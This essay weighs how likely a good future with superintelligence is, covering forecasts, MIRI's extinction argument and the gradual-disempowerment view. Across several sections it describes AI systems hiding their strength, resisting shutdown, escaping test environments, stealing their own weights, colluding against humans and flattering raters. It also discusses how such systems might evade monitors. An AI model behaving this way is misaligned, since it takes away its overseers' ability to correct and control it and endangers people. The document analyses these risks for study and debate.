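# How likely a good future with superintelligence is, and whether individuals can change the odds

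## What the question asks

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, including strategy and scientific research. Nobody has built it yet, but several of the largest AI companies openly aim to. The question has two parts. The first is whether a future in which people survive, keep their dignity and still direct their own lives is improbable if developers carry on as they are. The second is whether many individuals can change that probability through their actions, and by how much.

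### Superintelligence and how near it is

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much capability they require. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public call for a ban on developing it, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) distinguishes two levels. "Full" artificial general intelligence (AGI) does essentially all human mental work, unaided, at or above the level of top experts. Superintelligence outperforms human experts even when they pool their knowledge. At minimum, he suggests picturing a great many AGIs, each well beyond the best human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating closely. The distinction matters for timelines because forecasters often predict when AGI will arrive and then argue about how much longer superintelligence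 would take.

By late 2026 some of the people who follow the work most closely thought the lower level might be little more than a year away. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Its biggest single reason was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), for which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined the developer Anthropic from the inside. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found capabilities there advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because AI now does part of the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam Altman, the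 head of OpenAI, said in December that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Other evidence points to a longer wait. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's benchmark with OpenAI's records of its staff's use of AI, and found that the extrapolations overstated the length of task that AI completes reliably by a factor of 33. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) expects AI to automate AI research soon, but still considers a runaway from there to superintelligence "far from inevitable", because a shortage of computing power for experiments could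 slow it.

Much of the dispute about what would happen next concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Aguirre breaks the task into finding out what people want, building systems that regularly act on it, and making systems that care about it instead of behaving as if they did. The last is the hardest to verify, since a system that pretends to care will behave like one that does for as long as pretending serves its aims. He also points out that "what people want" depends on which people are meant. A system may serve its user, or it may serve humanity in general and sometimes refuse its user's requests. Alignment therefore does not guarantee a good future, since a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed a dictator would still be aligned.

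### Survival, dignity and agency

A good future must meet three conditions. The simplest is survival, which means that humanity continues and the arrival of superintelligence does not kill most of the people alive at the time.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant contrasted dignity with price. Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a person cannot, so nobody may treat a person merely as a means. If machines replace workers and their labour no longer earns a wage, the workers keep their dignity in Kant's sense, but they may well lose the bargaining power that made others respect it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master may live pleasantly but is still dominated, because that life depends on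 the master's mood. By this standard, people keep their dignity only if their standing does not depend on the goodwill of a ruler, a company or a machine.

Agency is the power to shape what happens. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, Amartya Sen separated a person's well-being (how well their life goes) from their agency (what they can bring about in pursuit of goals they value), and noted that one can rise while the other falls. Agency includes private choices, such as what work to do, where to live and whom to spend time with, as well as a real say in public affairs.

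Suppose machines govern a country under a fixed charter. Everyone has a house, good medicine and courteous treatment, and the charter binds the machines so tightly that nobody, human or artificial, can single out a citizen for abuse. The machines also decide where people live, what they study and how the town spends its money, because they judge such things better. Citizens may object, but their objections have no effect. The country would score very well on income, health and reported happiness. It meets the condition of survival and appears to meet the condition of dignity, but it fails on agency. Pettit might well reply that people who cannot contest the charter are dominated by whatever keeps it in force, in which case the country fails on dignity too.

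Several writers on AI take this kind of case seriously. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes AIs just well-disposed enough to let humanity live on, much as people would presumably spare a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so were safe and took almost no resources. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* goes further and argues that creating superintelligent agents, even aligned ones, would probably be a kind of existential catastrophe, because a bright future depends on people's autonomy. Developers appeal to the same values. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, hopes for a world in which individual "agency, and fulfillment significantly increase", and adds that this outcome is not guaranteed. The disagreement is therefore more about what will happen than about what would be good. The three conditions also require far less than a near-best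 future, meaning one with at least 90% of the value of the best that humanity could reach.

### The present course and the senses of "by default"

Aguirre describes a handful of private companies racing each other to develop AI, with little outside oversight, at a time of high tension between states. The companies hope to profit by replacing human labour, which makes up a large share of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion a year. Governments join in because they fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. He thinks both motives rest on a belief that intelligence is power, and on each racer's confidence that it would be the best holder of that power. The process also reinforces itself, because success attracts money and talent and AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He concludes that people will lose control of AI if this course continues.

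He wrote that in March 2025, and the course has changed slightly since. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. These delays are a matter of weeks, and the race continues. OpenAI has also proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, but Constantin notes that it has not proposed where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen if a company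 broke the agreement.

Whether a good future is improbable "by default" depends on what "by default" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways. It can mean that nobody makes any effort, so there is no alignment research, security or regulation. It can mean that present efforts continue under today's incentives, with no large new attempt to change course. It can also mean the single most likely outcome, whatever efforts lead to it.

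One person can give a different answer under each meaning of "by default" without contradiction. Suppose an engineer thinks a good future would have a 10% chance if nobody made any effort. Given the work now under way, she puts the chance at 45%, and she divides the other 55% between extinction (25%) and a comfortable life without influence (30%). If "by default" means with no effort, she thinks a good future is very improbable. If it means with present efforts, she thinks a good future is slightly less likely than not. If it means the most likely single outcome, a good future is the default, at 45%. But that last answer depends on how she groups the outcomes. If she combines the two bad ones into "a bad future", that becomes the most likely outcome, at 55%, though none of her beliefs has changed.

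An unqualified "by default" is best read as meaning that present efforts continue, because that gives anyone deciding whether to act a baseline against which to measure a new effort. This reading still leaves some cases unclear. It includes Anthropic's delay and excludes a treaty that nobody has drafted, but a public backlash that most observers already expect could count either way. Forecasters can at least state their assumption, as Lifland and colleagues do when they predict that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

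### Probabilities for an event with no track record

A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 30% chance of going well is stating a degree of belief. An insurer can base a 1% chance that a house will burn down this year on thousands of similar houses, but there are no earlier superintelligences to count. Frank Ramsey, in "Truth and Probability" (1926), proposed measuring the strength of a belief by the bets a person would accept. Someone 30% sure of an event would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it happens. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so here the bet is only a way to express how strong the belief is. A percentage is still clearer than words alone. Sanders reports that Altman said in December that his confidence in full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI without human help) going well for people was "not super-high",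 which a listener could take to mean 20% or 70%.

A degree of belief can still be unreasonable if it conflicts with the person's other beliefs. Someone 60% sure of a good future and also 60% sure of a bad one would pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the future is good, and 60 cents for another that returns $1 if it is bad. Exactly one ticket would pay out, so they would lose 20 cents whatever happened. A belief can also be unreasonable if it doesn't change in response to evidence. Less than three months before METR's assessment, the most aggressive of the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. They read the assessment as showing such a speed-up. Suppose a rival model had given that result a 40% chance, and they had trusted their own model over the rival by five to one. The result was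 more than ten times as probable on the rival model, so the odds should move from five to one in favour of their own model to more than two to one against it. Lifland and colleagues did bring their dates forward and look for the fault in their model.

Forecasters' past accuracy on related questions matters too. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked a detailed scenario they had published and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were only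 slightly too optimistic. Because these scores only cover the speed of AI progress, they give some reason to trust company leaders on dates, but very little reason to trust them on whether people will keep control afterwards, which nobody has a record of predicting.

First attempts can also surprise the people who understand them best. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers had a far better theory of their bomb than anyone has of superintelligence, but they expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

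Where theory is thin, people rely on analogies, and these conflict. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws on history, in which the stronger party often dictates the future and the weaker one loses its agency. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory and concludes that even misaligned AGI is quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate people, and more likely to do things like cooperate with them. Neither set of cases includes a mind that can copy itself and think at a hundred times human speed, so one such analogy is too weak to justify a probability of 1% or 99%. An argument that shows why things must go a certain way could justify a number that extreme if every step held. It is also reasonable to give a range, such as 20 to 50%, which excludes both complacency and despair without requiring anyone to judge whether 34% is better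 than 35%.

### How likely and how changeable

Two people may both give a good future a 30% chance but disagree entirely about what anyone can do. One thinks everything depends on whether alignment is technically feasible in the time available, which campaigning will not change. The other thinks it depends on whether two governments sign a treaty, which campaigning might well change. So knowing the probability isn't enough to work out how much people can change it. Likewise, we could know that a campaign would add ten percentage points without knowing whether it would raise the chance from 5% to 15% or from 80% to 90%. The two are related at the extremes, because a probability close to zero or one usually takes more effort to shift by a given number of points. This is why later calculations use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

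Aguirre's forecast is grim, but he is quite hopeful that it can be changed. He thinks governments could measure and cap the computing power that goes into AI, make developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems, and tie regulation to risk. He thinks they could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, but that the political will is missing. Even if he is right about what a great many people could do together, how much any one of them could contribute is a separate question. If a million people together raised the chance of a good future by ten percentage points, the average contribution would be one in ten million. Whether that is negligible depends on how much is at stake and how unevenly the influence is spread.

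People hold roughly four positions on how likely a good future with superintelligence is. Some think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly destroy humanity. Others think people may well survive, and even have obedient AI, but lose control over society, either gradually as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, or suddenly as a few people use it to seize power. A third group accepts that humanity may well survive and stay in charge, but argues that most such futures would be far worse than the best achievable ones. A fourth group expects a good outcome because they think developers have strong reasons to build systems people can trust and society will correct its mistakes as it goes.

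## The view that superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity

The best-known case for expecting extinction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI, a nonprofit, spent about two decades on the alignment problem before turning in 2024 to campaigning for a worldwide halt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence with methods and understanding at all like today's would kill everyone on Earth, no matter who built it.

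The chance of extinction therefore depends on whether somebody builds superintelligence. In *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case, MIRI's research leaders put that chance at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Their forecast is for the present course, including the efforts already under way. Yudkowsky has gone higher, once telling a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus (2025) reports this in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the legal and security publication Lawfare.

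### From training to unintended aims

The argument starts with how companies make AI. A language model begins as billions of random numbers, called weights. A training program feeds the model some text, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the right answer more probable. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that after billions of repetitions the output becomes intelligent. Engineers wrote the training program, but nobody wrote the weights, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that AI is grown and not crafted. They compare this to parents, who know how to make a baby but cannot tell from its DNA how it will behave.

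Few researchers would dispute that. Some can now inspect parts of a model's internal workings, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that seeing a problem is different from being able to fix it. MIRI also worries that if developers reject every candidate model whose internal reasoning looks dangerous, they will favour candidates whose dangerous reasoning doesn't show.

MIRI also says that training an AI to succeed produces something like wanting, in a sense that implies nothing about feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, "wants" to win in that it guards its queen, lays traps and finds a new plan whenever its opponent blocks the old one. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long projects despite surprises must be persistent in this way, and companies are trying to build such systems because customers will pay for them.

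The next step in the argument is that the system will want the wrong things, and the main support for this is an analogy with evolution. In prehistory, people who sought out energy-rich food left more descendants, but natural selection gave them a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories as such. When their descendants learned enough chemistry, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Nobody could have predicted this by looking at early humans. On this account, training similarly produces drives that accompany the desired behaviour in the training environment but no longer do so once the system has more control over its surroundings.

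Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells the book's example of Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat with delight all day. With one small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and builds those. With a larger one, it prefers angry partners to happy ones, for no reason anyone could have foreseen. The example is meant to show that a sensible person estimating how far an AI's aims might drift would never include a result as odd as the one evolution produced in us.

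MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue, from inner alignment, which means getting a chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty. It argues that developers are nowhere near being able to give a system a goal they choose, even one it would follow too literally, like a genie granting a wish.

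The best objection is that evolution is a poor model of engineering. Kraus notes that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, check how it was going, add clever test cases and change course. Evolution also did not take place inside companies that had to sell useful products and obey the law. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is a 70% chance that ordinary training will be enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment. By ordinary training he means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more common.

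Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied to him at length. Harms argues that RLHF teaches a system to please its raters, so a system rated by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery. When raters prefer to hear something false, training pushes the system towards flattery. The two also disagree about whether today's well-behaved models are already aligned or merely too weak to do much harm.

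The evolution analogy shows that a process which selects for one thing can produce a mind that cares about other things. It gives weaker support to the claim that people won't be among the things a superintelligence cares about. Humans ended up with a sweet tooth, but they also ended up loving their children, which is fairly close to what natural selection favoured. MIRI would answer that fairly close isn't good enough, because a goal that is harmless in a weak system can be lethal when a very capable one pursues it to extremes. That may be right, but we can't settle a claim about such extremes from the history of human appetites.

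### From unintended aims to extinction

Suppose an AI's aim is to move a ball up a hill. Anyone standing in the way is an obstacle, and so is anyone who might switch the AI off or give it a different aim, because the ball might then never reach the top. This is true even if the AI has no survival instinct. Energy, materials and influence also help with almost any aim, so the AI would compete with people for them.

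MIRI describes three ways a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. It might take the air, water, sunlight and land that people live on. It might remove people because they could build a rival AI. Or it might ignore them and expand its machinery so fast that waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable within months. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that none of this requires malice, since most people wish orangutans well, yet people still cut down their forests because they want the land.

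Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence might keep people around as trading partners. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading. If the land that feeds one worker could instead power computers that do a thousand workers' jobs, an AI indifferent to the worker would do better to take the land. People stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and after that the survival of horses depended on human affection.

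Horses and orangutans both still exist, so these examples support a slightly different conclusion from the one MIRI draws. People have treated orangutans terribly but also pay for reserves, because some people care a little and reserves are cheap. A superintelligence with even a slight regard for people might do the same. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes this possibility with its octopuses. The argument that humanity would lose control is therefore stronger than the argument that everyone would die, which requires the AI's regard for people to be almost exactly zero or to take a form as unwelcome as Mink's.

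### Whether it would win

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years' worth of thinking each week. Their experiments would not speed up as much, but they could simulate a great deal and test rarely, as designers of space probes do. They could also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which make each experiment quick. MIRI expects such a system to hide its strength until it could win, and to prepare several attacks, only one of which would have to succeed.

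Yudkowsky and Soares call the prediction that superintelligence would destroy humanity an "easy call", and predicting the date or method a "hard call". They compare this to a game between an amateur and the chess program Stockfish. Anyone who knows Stockfish can say that it will win, but nobody can say which moves it will play, since a person who could predict each move would play as well as Stockfish. This is their most useful analogy, because it answers the common demand that pessimists explain exactly how an AI would defeat humanity.

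Still, chess players begin with equal forces. A grandmaster who starts a queen ahead should beat Stockfish, and humanity starts with all the power stations, chip factories and armies. The outcome is only easy to predict if the difference in ability outweighs that head start. MIRI answers that real life offers an attacker far more options than a chessboard does. Alexander suggests, more mundanely, that people will give up their advantage themselves, as investors compete to build automated factories for AI and companies hand over the running of the economy because it makes money.

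Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. The book tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from its company, steals its own weights, and releases a virus that gives people cancer. Society gives it vast computing power to look for cures, and eventually it no longer needs people. Kraus says people could strengthen each obstacle that Sable gets past. AI companies could protect their weights, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap, fast models could check everything a stronger model writes for signs of plotting. By then, billions of other capable AI agents might also be in the way.

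Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might well collude with each other and leave humans out. Kraus answers that alignment need not be perfect to prevent a conspiracy on that scale. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply works only if alignment has failed almost everywhere. If developers had aligned even half of the agents, a misaligned superintelligence would face opponents much closer to its own level.

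### A single attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first attempt at superintelligence that matters has to succeed, because nobody would survive a failure to correct the mistake. In other fields, engineers mostly learn from failure, and even the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test could correct their theory afterward.

Testing beforehand is of limited help because a misaligned system that cannot yet win can pretend to be aligned. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power. Another comparison is to a spacecraft that has to work near Mars after being tested only on Earth. The book adds two more fields where failures are hard to recover from. In a nuclear reactor, a reaction can run away faster than operators can respond, and in computer security, an intelligent opponent searches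 for whatever case the designers missed.

Both reviewers find this step the hardest to accept. Kraus says Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why there should be a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI that could end everything. He suggests they may expect a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. Alexander has argued with them about it and still doesn't understand their reasons. In the Sable story, the leap comes from a fictional technique called parallel scaling, and he complains that this assumes the very point on which they and more moderate pessimists disagree. He finds it more plausible that many competing AIs will improve over several years, which would give developers some time to catch the misaligned ones. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think developers would waste that time.

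A weaker form of the argument does not require a sudden leap. Even if AI improves smoothly, there will be a first system, or a first group of systems, that could revolt successfully, and no earlier test can have put a system in quite that position. But smooth progress makes the earlier tests more informative. If developers caught last year's model in a clumsy attempt to escape, and it was nearly as capable as this year's, they have learned something about this year's model. They would have learned much less if a sudden leap separated the two.

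Weaker systems might also do some of the alignment research, which Kraus considers perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to find a solution by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. The second reply seems too strong as a general rule. Finding a flaw in a safety method can take months even when checking it takes an afternoon, so people could use an AI they didn't trust for that kind of work. The reply is more convincing when people must make the final judgement that a method will work on a mind far beyond any tested so far. MIRI also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help, because too few people could recognise a sound proposal and reject all the others. Part of its pessimism is therefore about institutions, which can change.

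Kraus thinks the book assumes that society will reach superintelligence without noticing the danger, when job losses, scams or an AI-assisted attack could cause alarm long before. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity responds badly to shocks. The events of 2026 give some support to each side. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the book's first anniversary, recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, and that OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and incompletely. Yet MIRI noted in the autumn that heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown; developers, though, have so far paused for only a few weeks.

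### How the steps combine

The book's conclusion holds only if the decisive systems have aims with no real regard for people, nobody notices in time and stops them, and they are able to win. The probability that all of these hold is the product of their probabilities, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. If an argument needs five such steps and each is 90% likely, its conclusion has a probability of 59%. At 80% each, the probability is about a third. For the conclusion to be more than 90% likely, the five steps would need to average about 98%.

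Bentham's Bulldog reasons this way and arrives at a far lower figure. He gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training aligns them, 70% that better methods work if it doesn't, 60% that a near-disaster leads people to shut the systems down, and 20% that the AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that none of these happens is 2.6% (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8), which he still considers an outrageous risk.

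Harms accuses him of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. Yudkowsky says that people who split an event into stages tend to give each stage a middling probability, forget that there may be other routes to the same end, and adjust their later estimates too little after assuming that earlier stages went badly. To show how middling guesses mislead, Harms uses an example that favours his own side. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years has unintentionally predicted a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

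Estimating each stage's risk without taking earlier failures into account can make doom look much less likely than it is. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with even odds. If it is hard, each of five steps has a 95% chance of going wrong, and if it is easy, 25%. Each step then has a 60% chance of going wrong on average, and someone who multiplies 60% five times gets an 8% chance that all five go wrong. The correct answer is 39%, because if the first few steps have gone wrong, alignment is almost certainly hard and the rest will probably go wrong too. Bentham's Bulldog says he does condition on the earlier failures, but Harms thinks he doesn't do it enough.

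However closely the steps are linked, the whole argument cannot be more probable than its least probable step. Someone who gives a 60% chance that a misaligned superintelligence would win cannot reach a 90% chance of extinction through this argument.

Other parts of the case need only one of several things to be true. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* lists speed, mathematical ability and easily added hardware among the advantages that could each be enough for AI to surpass human scientists. If an attacker has three independent plans, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 7 in 8. Similarly, any one of the three ways for people to die out would be enough, and any one of several companies or governments might build the system. These alternatives make it more likely that AI will surpass people and that an indifferent superintelligence would be deadly, but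 they add little support for the claim that the superintelligence will be indifferent, on which the rest of the case depends.

Soares has also reversed the argument by listing the many things that must go right for humanity to survive. In *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a critic accepts that much of the list is uncertain but considers some conditions quite likely to be met, especially if the others are. Ten conditions at 99% each still leave about a 90% chance of success. A world competent enough to meet one condition would probably meet several, so someone who multiplies the probabilities on Soares's list can commit the same fallacy in the opposite direction.

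*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* says the pessimists' real reason is an accumulation of many lines of evidence, not just a chain of steps. Harms says his pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none, and that a lay reader who finishes the book as confident as its authors has made a mistake. Experts do form beliefs this way, but it means that much of the support for a figure above 90% is experience that outsiders cannot examine. The published steps make extinction a serious possibility, and a reader who finds each one likely could put it at a third or a half. They support 90% only for someone already nearly certain both that training will fail to instil any regard for people and that nobody will correct the failure in time. Alexander, who accepts much of the case, puts the risk below 25%.

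Soares now sometimes states the claim more cautiously. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (September 2026), he called extinction "the most likely outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current techniques, a phrase that could mean 51% or 99%. He added that many AI researchers had come to accept a weaker view, that rushing ahead carries at least a 10% chance of extinction.

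### The halt and what it asks of people

MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere until scientists agree that they can build it safely, which MIRI thinks could take several generations of researchers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. It finds the risk of catastrophe acceptable in only one, in which countries build an "off switch" and then probably use it. The off switch would be the ability to track advanced chips, confine frontier work to a few monitored sites and shut that work down on command. MIRI hopes that governments will want one even if they reject a ban, since it would also help with smaller accidents. In late 2026, MIRI responded to the suggestion that someone could just unplug a rogue AI by saying that agents will probably soon be able to keep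 themselves running outside human control.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. Under the treaty the book proposes, as Alexander summarises it, inspectors would monitor any large collection of AI chips, governments would ban research that makes training cheaper, and members would bomb a rogue state's data centres as a last resort, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. He regards this as the standard approach to arms control, and a reasonable one if the book is right about the danger. He doesn't doubt that major powers could enforce such a treaty once they had agreed on it, but he would have liked to read more about how to get them to agree.

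The book asks politicians to signal that they would join a treaty if enough other powers did. It asks everyone else to talk to people they know, persuade colleagues, protest and vote. MIRI's requests in 2026 were more specific. In June, after Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) urged readers to ask their representatives to support an international halt. It also advertised a protest march in San Francisco and asked readers to recommend a documentary about AI that had sold about 80,000 cinema tickets in its first ten days.

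These requests are small compared with a 90% chance of extinction, but they are consistent with it. Harms describes the authors' position as conditional doom and conditional hope, because people still control whether anyone builds the machine. Bentham's Bulldog worries that readers will conclude that only a ban can help, when alignment research matters too. Harms replies that he does alignment research at MIRI every day, and that a ban is meant to give that research time to catch up.

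## The view that people would lose control even if AI obeys

MIRI's case depends on AI systems acquiring aims that their makers did not intend. Other researchers assume, at least for the sake of argument, that developers avoid this and every AI does what its owner asks. They still expect most people to lose their say over what happens to them. Institutions that no longer need people might stop serving them, or a few people might use obedient AI to seize power. Some philosophers add that even a superintelligence devoted to human welfare would leave people free only as long as it chose to.

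### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, it argues, is that these institutions depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, armies need soldiers, and governments need taxpayers who mostly comply without force. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because we have never seen institutions without it. David Duvenaud, a co-author and Toronto computer scientist, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He pointed out that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

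In the economy, people now do most of the work and most of the buying, so to make money, a firm usually has to offer something people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to decide what to weave or calculate. AI may take over those decisions too. Most people would then lose their wages, and with them their power as customers.

Competition is enough to cause this, even if no one wishes people harm. A firm that has people check every decision loses business to one that doesn't. An employer who hires a person has to pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage and follow safety rules, while running an AI brings few such costs. Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which widens the machines' lead. Duvenaud expects people will eventually think it irresponsible to let a human surgeon operate.

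Many economists would object that there is always some wage at which a person is worth hiring. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks the trouble of employing people would outweigh what they produced. Few employers would want a twelve-year-old's help at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. If the model is right, rising pay would not show that the danger had passed, even quite late in the process.

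Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live well on dividends or state payments but direct a shrinking share of a growing economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might still be almost free, because AI would make the thinking behind it cheap.

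Duvenaud described a family living in luxury on an acre of land. After enough growth, he said, others would come to see the acre as a scandalous waste, because the same sunlight could power millions of digital minds. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the Earth is a negligible part of the solar system, so reserving some of it for people would take up almost none of the available resources. Duvenaud asked who would make that promise. He said a united city government could protect a forest for its monkeys, but if the city grows piecemeal, whoever lives at the forest's edge has good reason to build on it.

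This last stage requires more than obedient AI, because AIs that own property, or people acting on their behalf, would also have to want the acre. Duvenaud doubts that AIs would stay without legal rights for ever if they were the most productive and charismatic beings in the world, but he calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story. The case that people would lose influence is much stronger than the case that they would become destitute.

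### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition in which ideas, customs and stories spread if people adopt them. Some harmful ideas spread very well, but until now every idea has needed living people to carry it, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread because it suits those systems, even if it harms the people who hold it.

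An early and fairly harmless case is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave similarly. In 2025, when OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o, so many users had become attached to it that the company reversed its decision. Duvenaud concedes that these users had not lost power, since they got what they wanted, but he thinks the episode shows that people will campaign to give resources to AIs.

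The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that as long as people have most of the money, they will be the main customers for culture, so it will suit them. Duvenaud replied that culture made for people could survive but would be a small niche beside what machines made for each other. This suggests that people would lose their culture mainly because they had already lost their economic power, so the cultural part of the argument adds less than it seems to. The most plausible way culture could matter independently is that persuasive machines could talk people out of using the power they still had.

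The argument about the state has more historical support. Duvenaud cites an account that Prussia began educating its subjects in the 1700s because armies of musketeers were beating knights and poorly armed peasants. The elites disliked the change, but military competition forced it on them. If a state's strength comes to depend on machines instead of people, the same competition could push it to spend less on educating them.

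Political scientists study "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Duvenaud says that in Saudi Arabia, a well-connected class holds comfortable posts and can expect to lose them if it makes trouble. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it already had a strong democratic government, which committed to sharing the proceeds. So a state can stop needing its citizens' taxes and still treat them well, at least for some decades. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and hospitals. No country has yet been able to do without its people in every role at once.

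Duvenaud also thinks unemployment would make politics more bitter. People whose only income was a state payment would have plenty of free time and a strong reason to demand a larger share for their own group. Governments would want to restrict this agitation, and the economy would no longer depend on people moving about freely. He believes Canada ended its COVID lockdowns sooner than its health officials wanted because people had to get back to work. Wiblin doubted that rivalry between states would be fierce enough to force such a crackdown on a population that still had money and wanted to keep its rights. Duvenaud agreed that governments might see the danger and coordinate in time.

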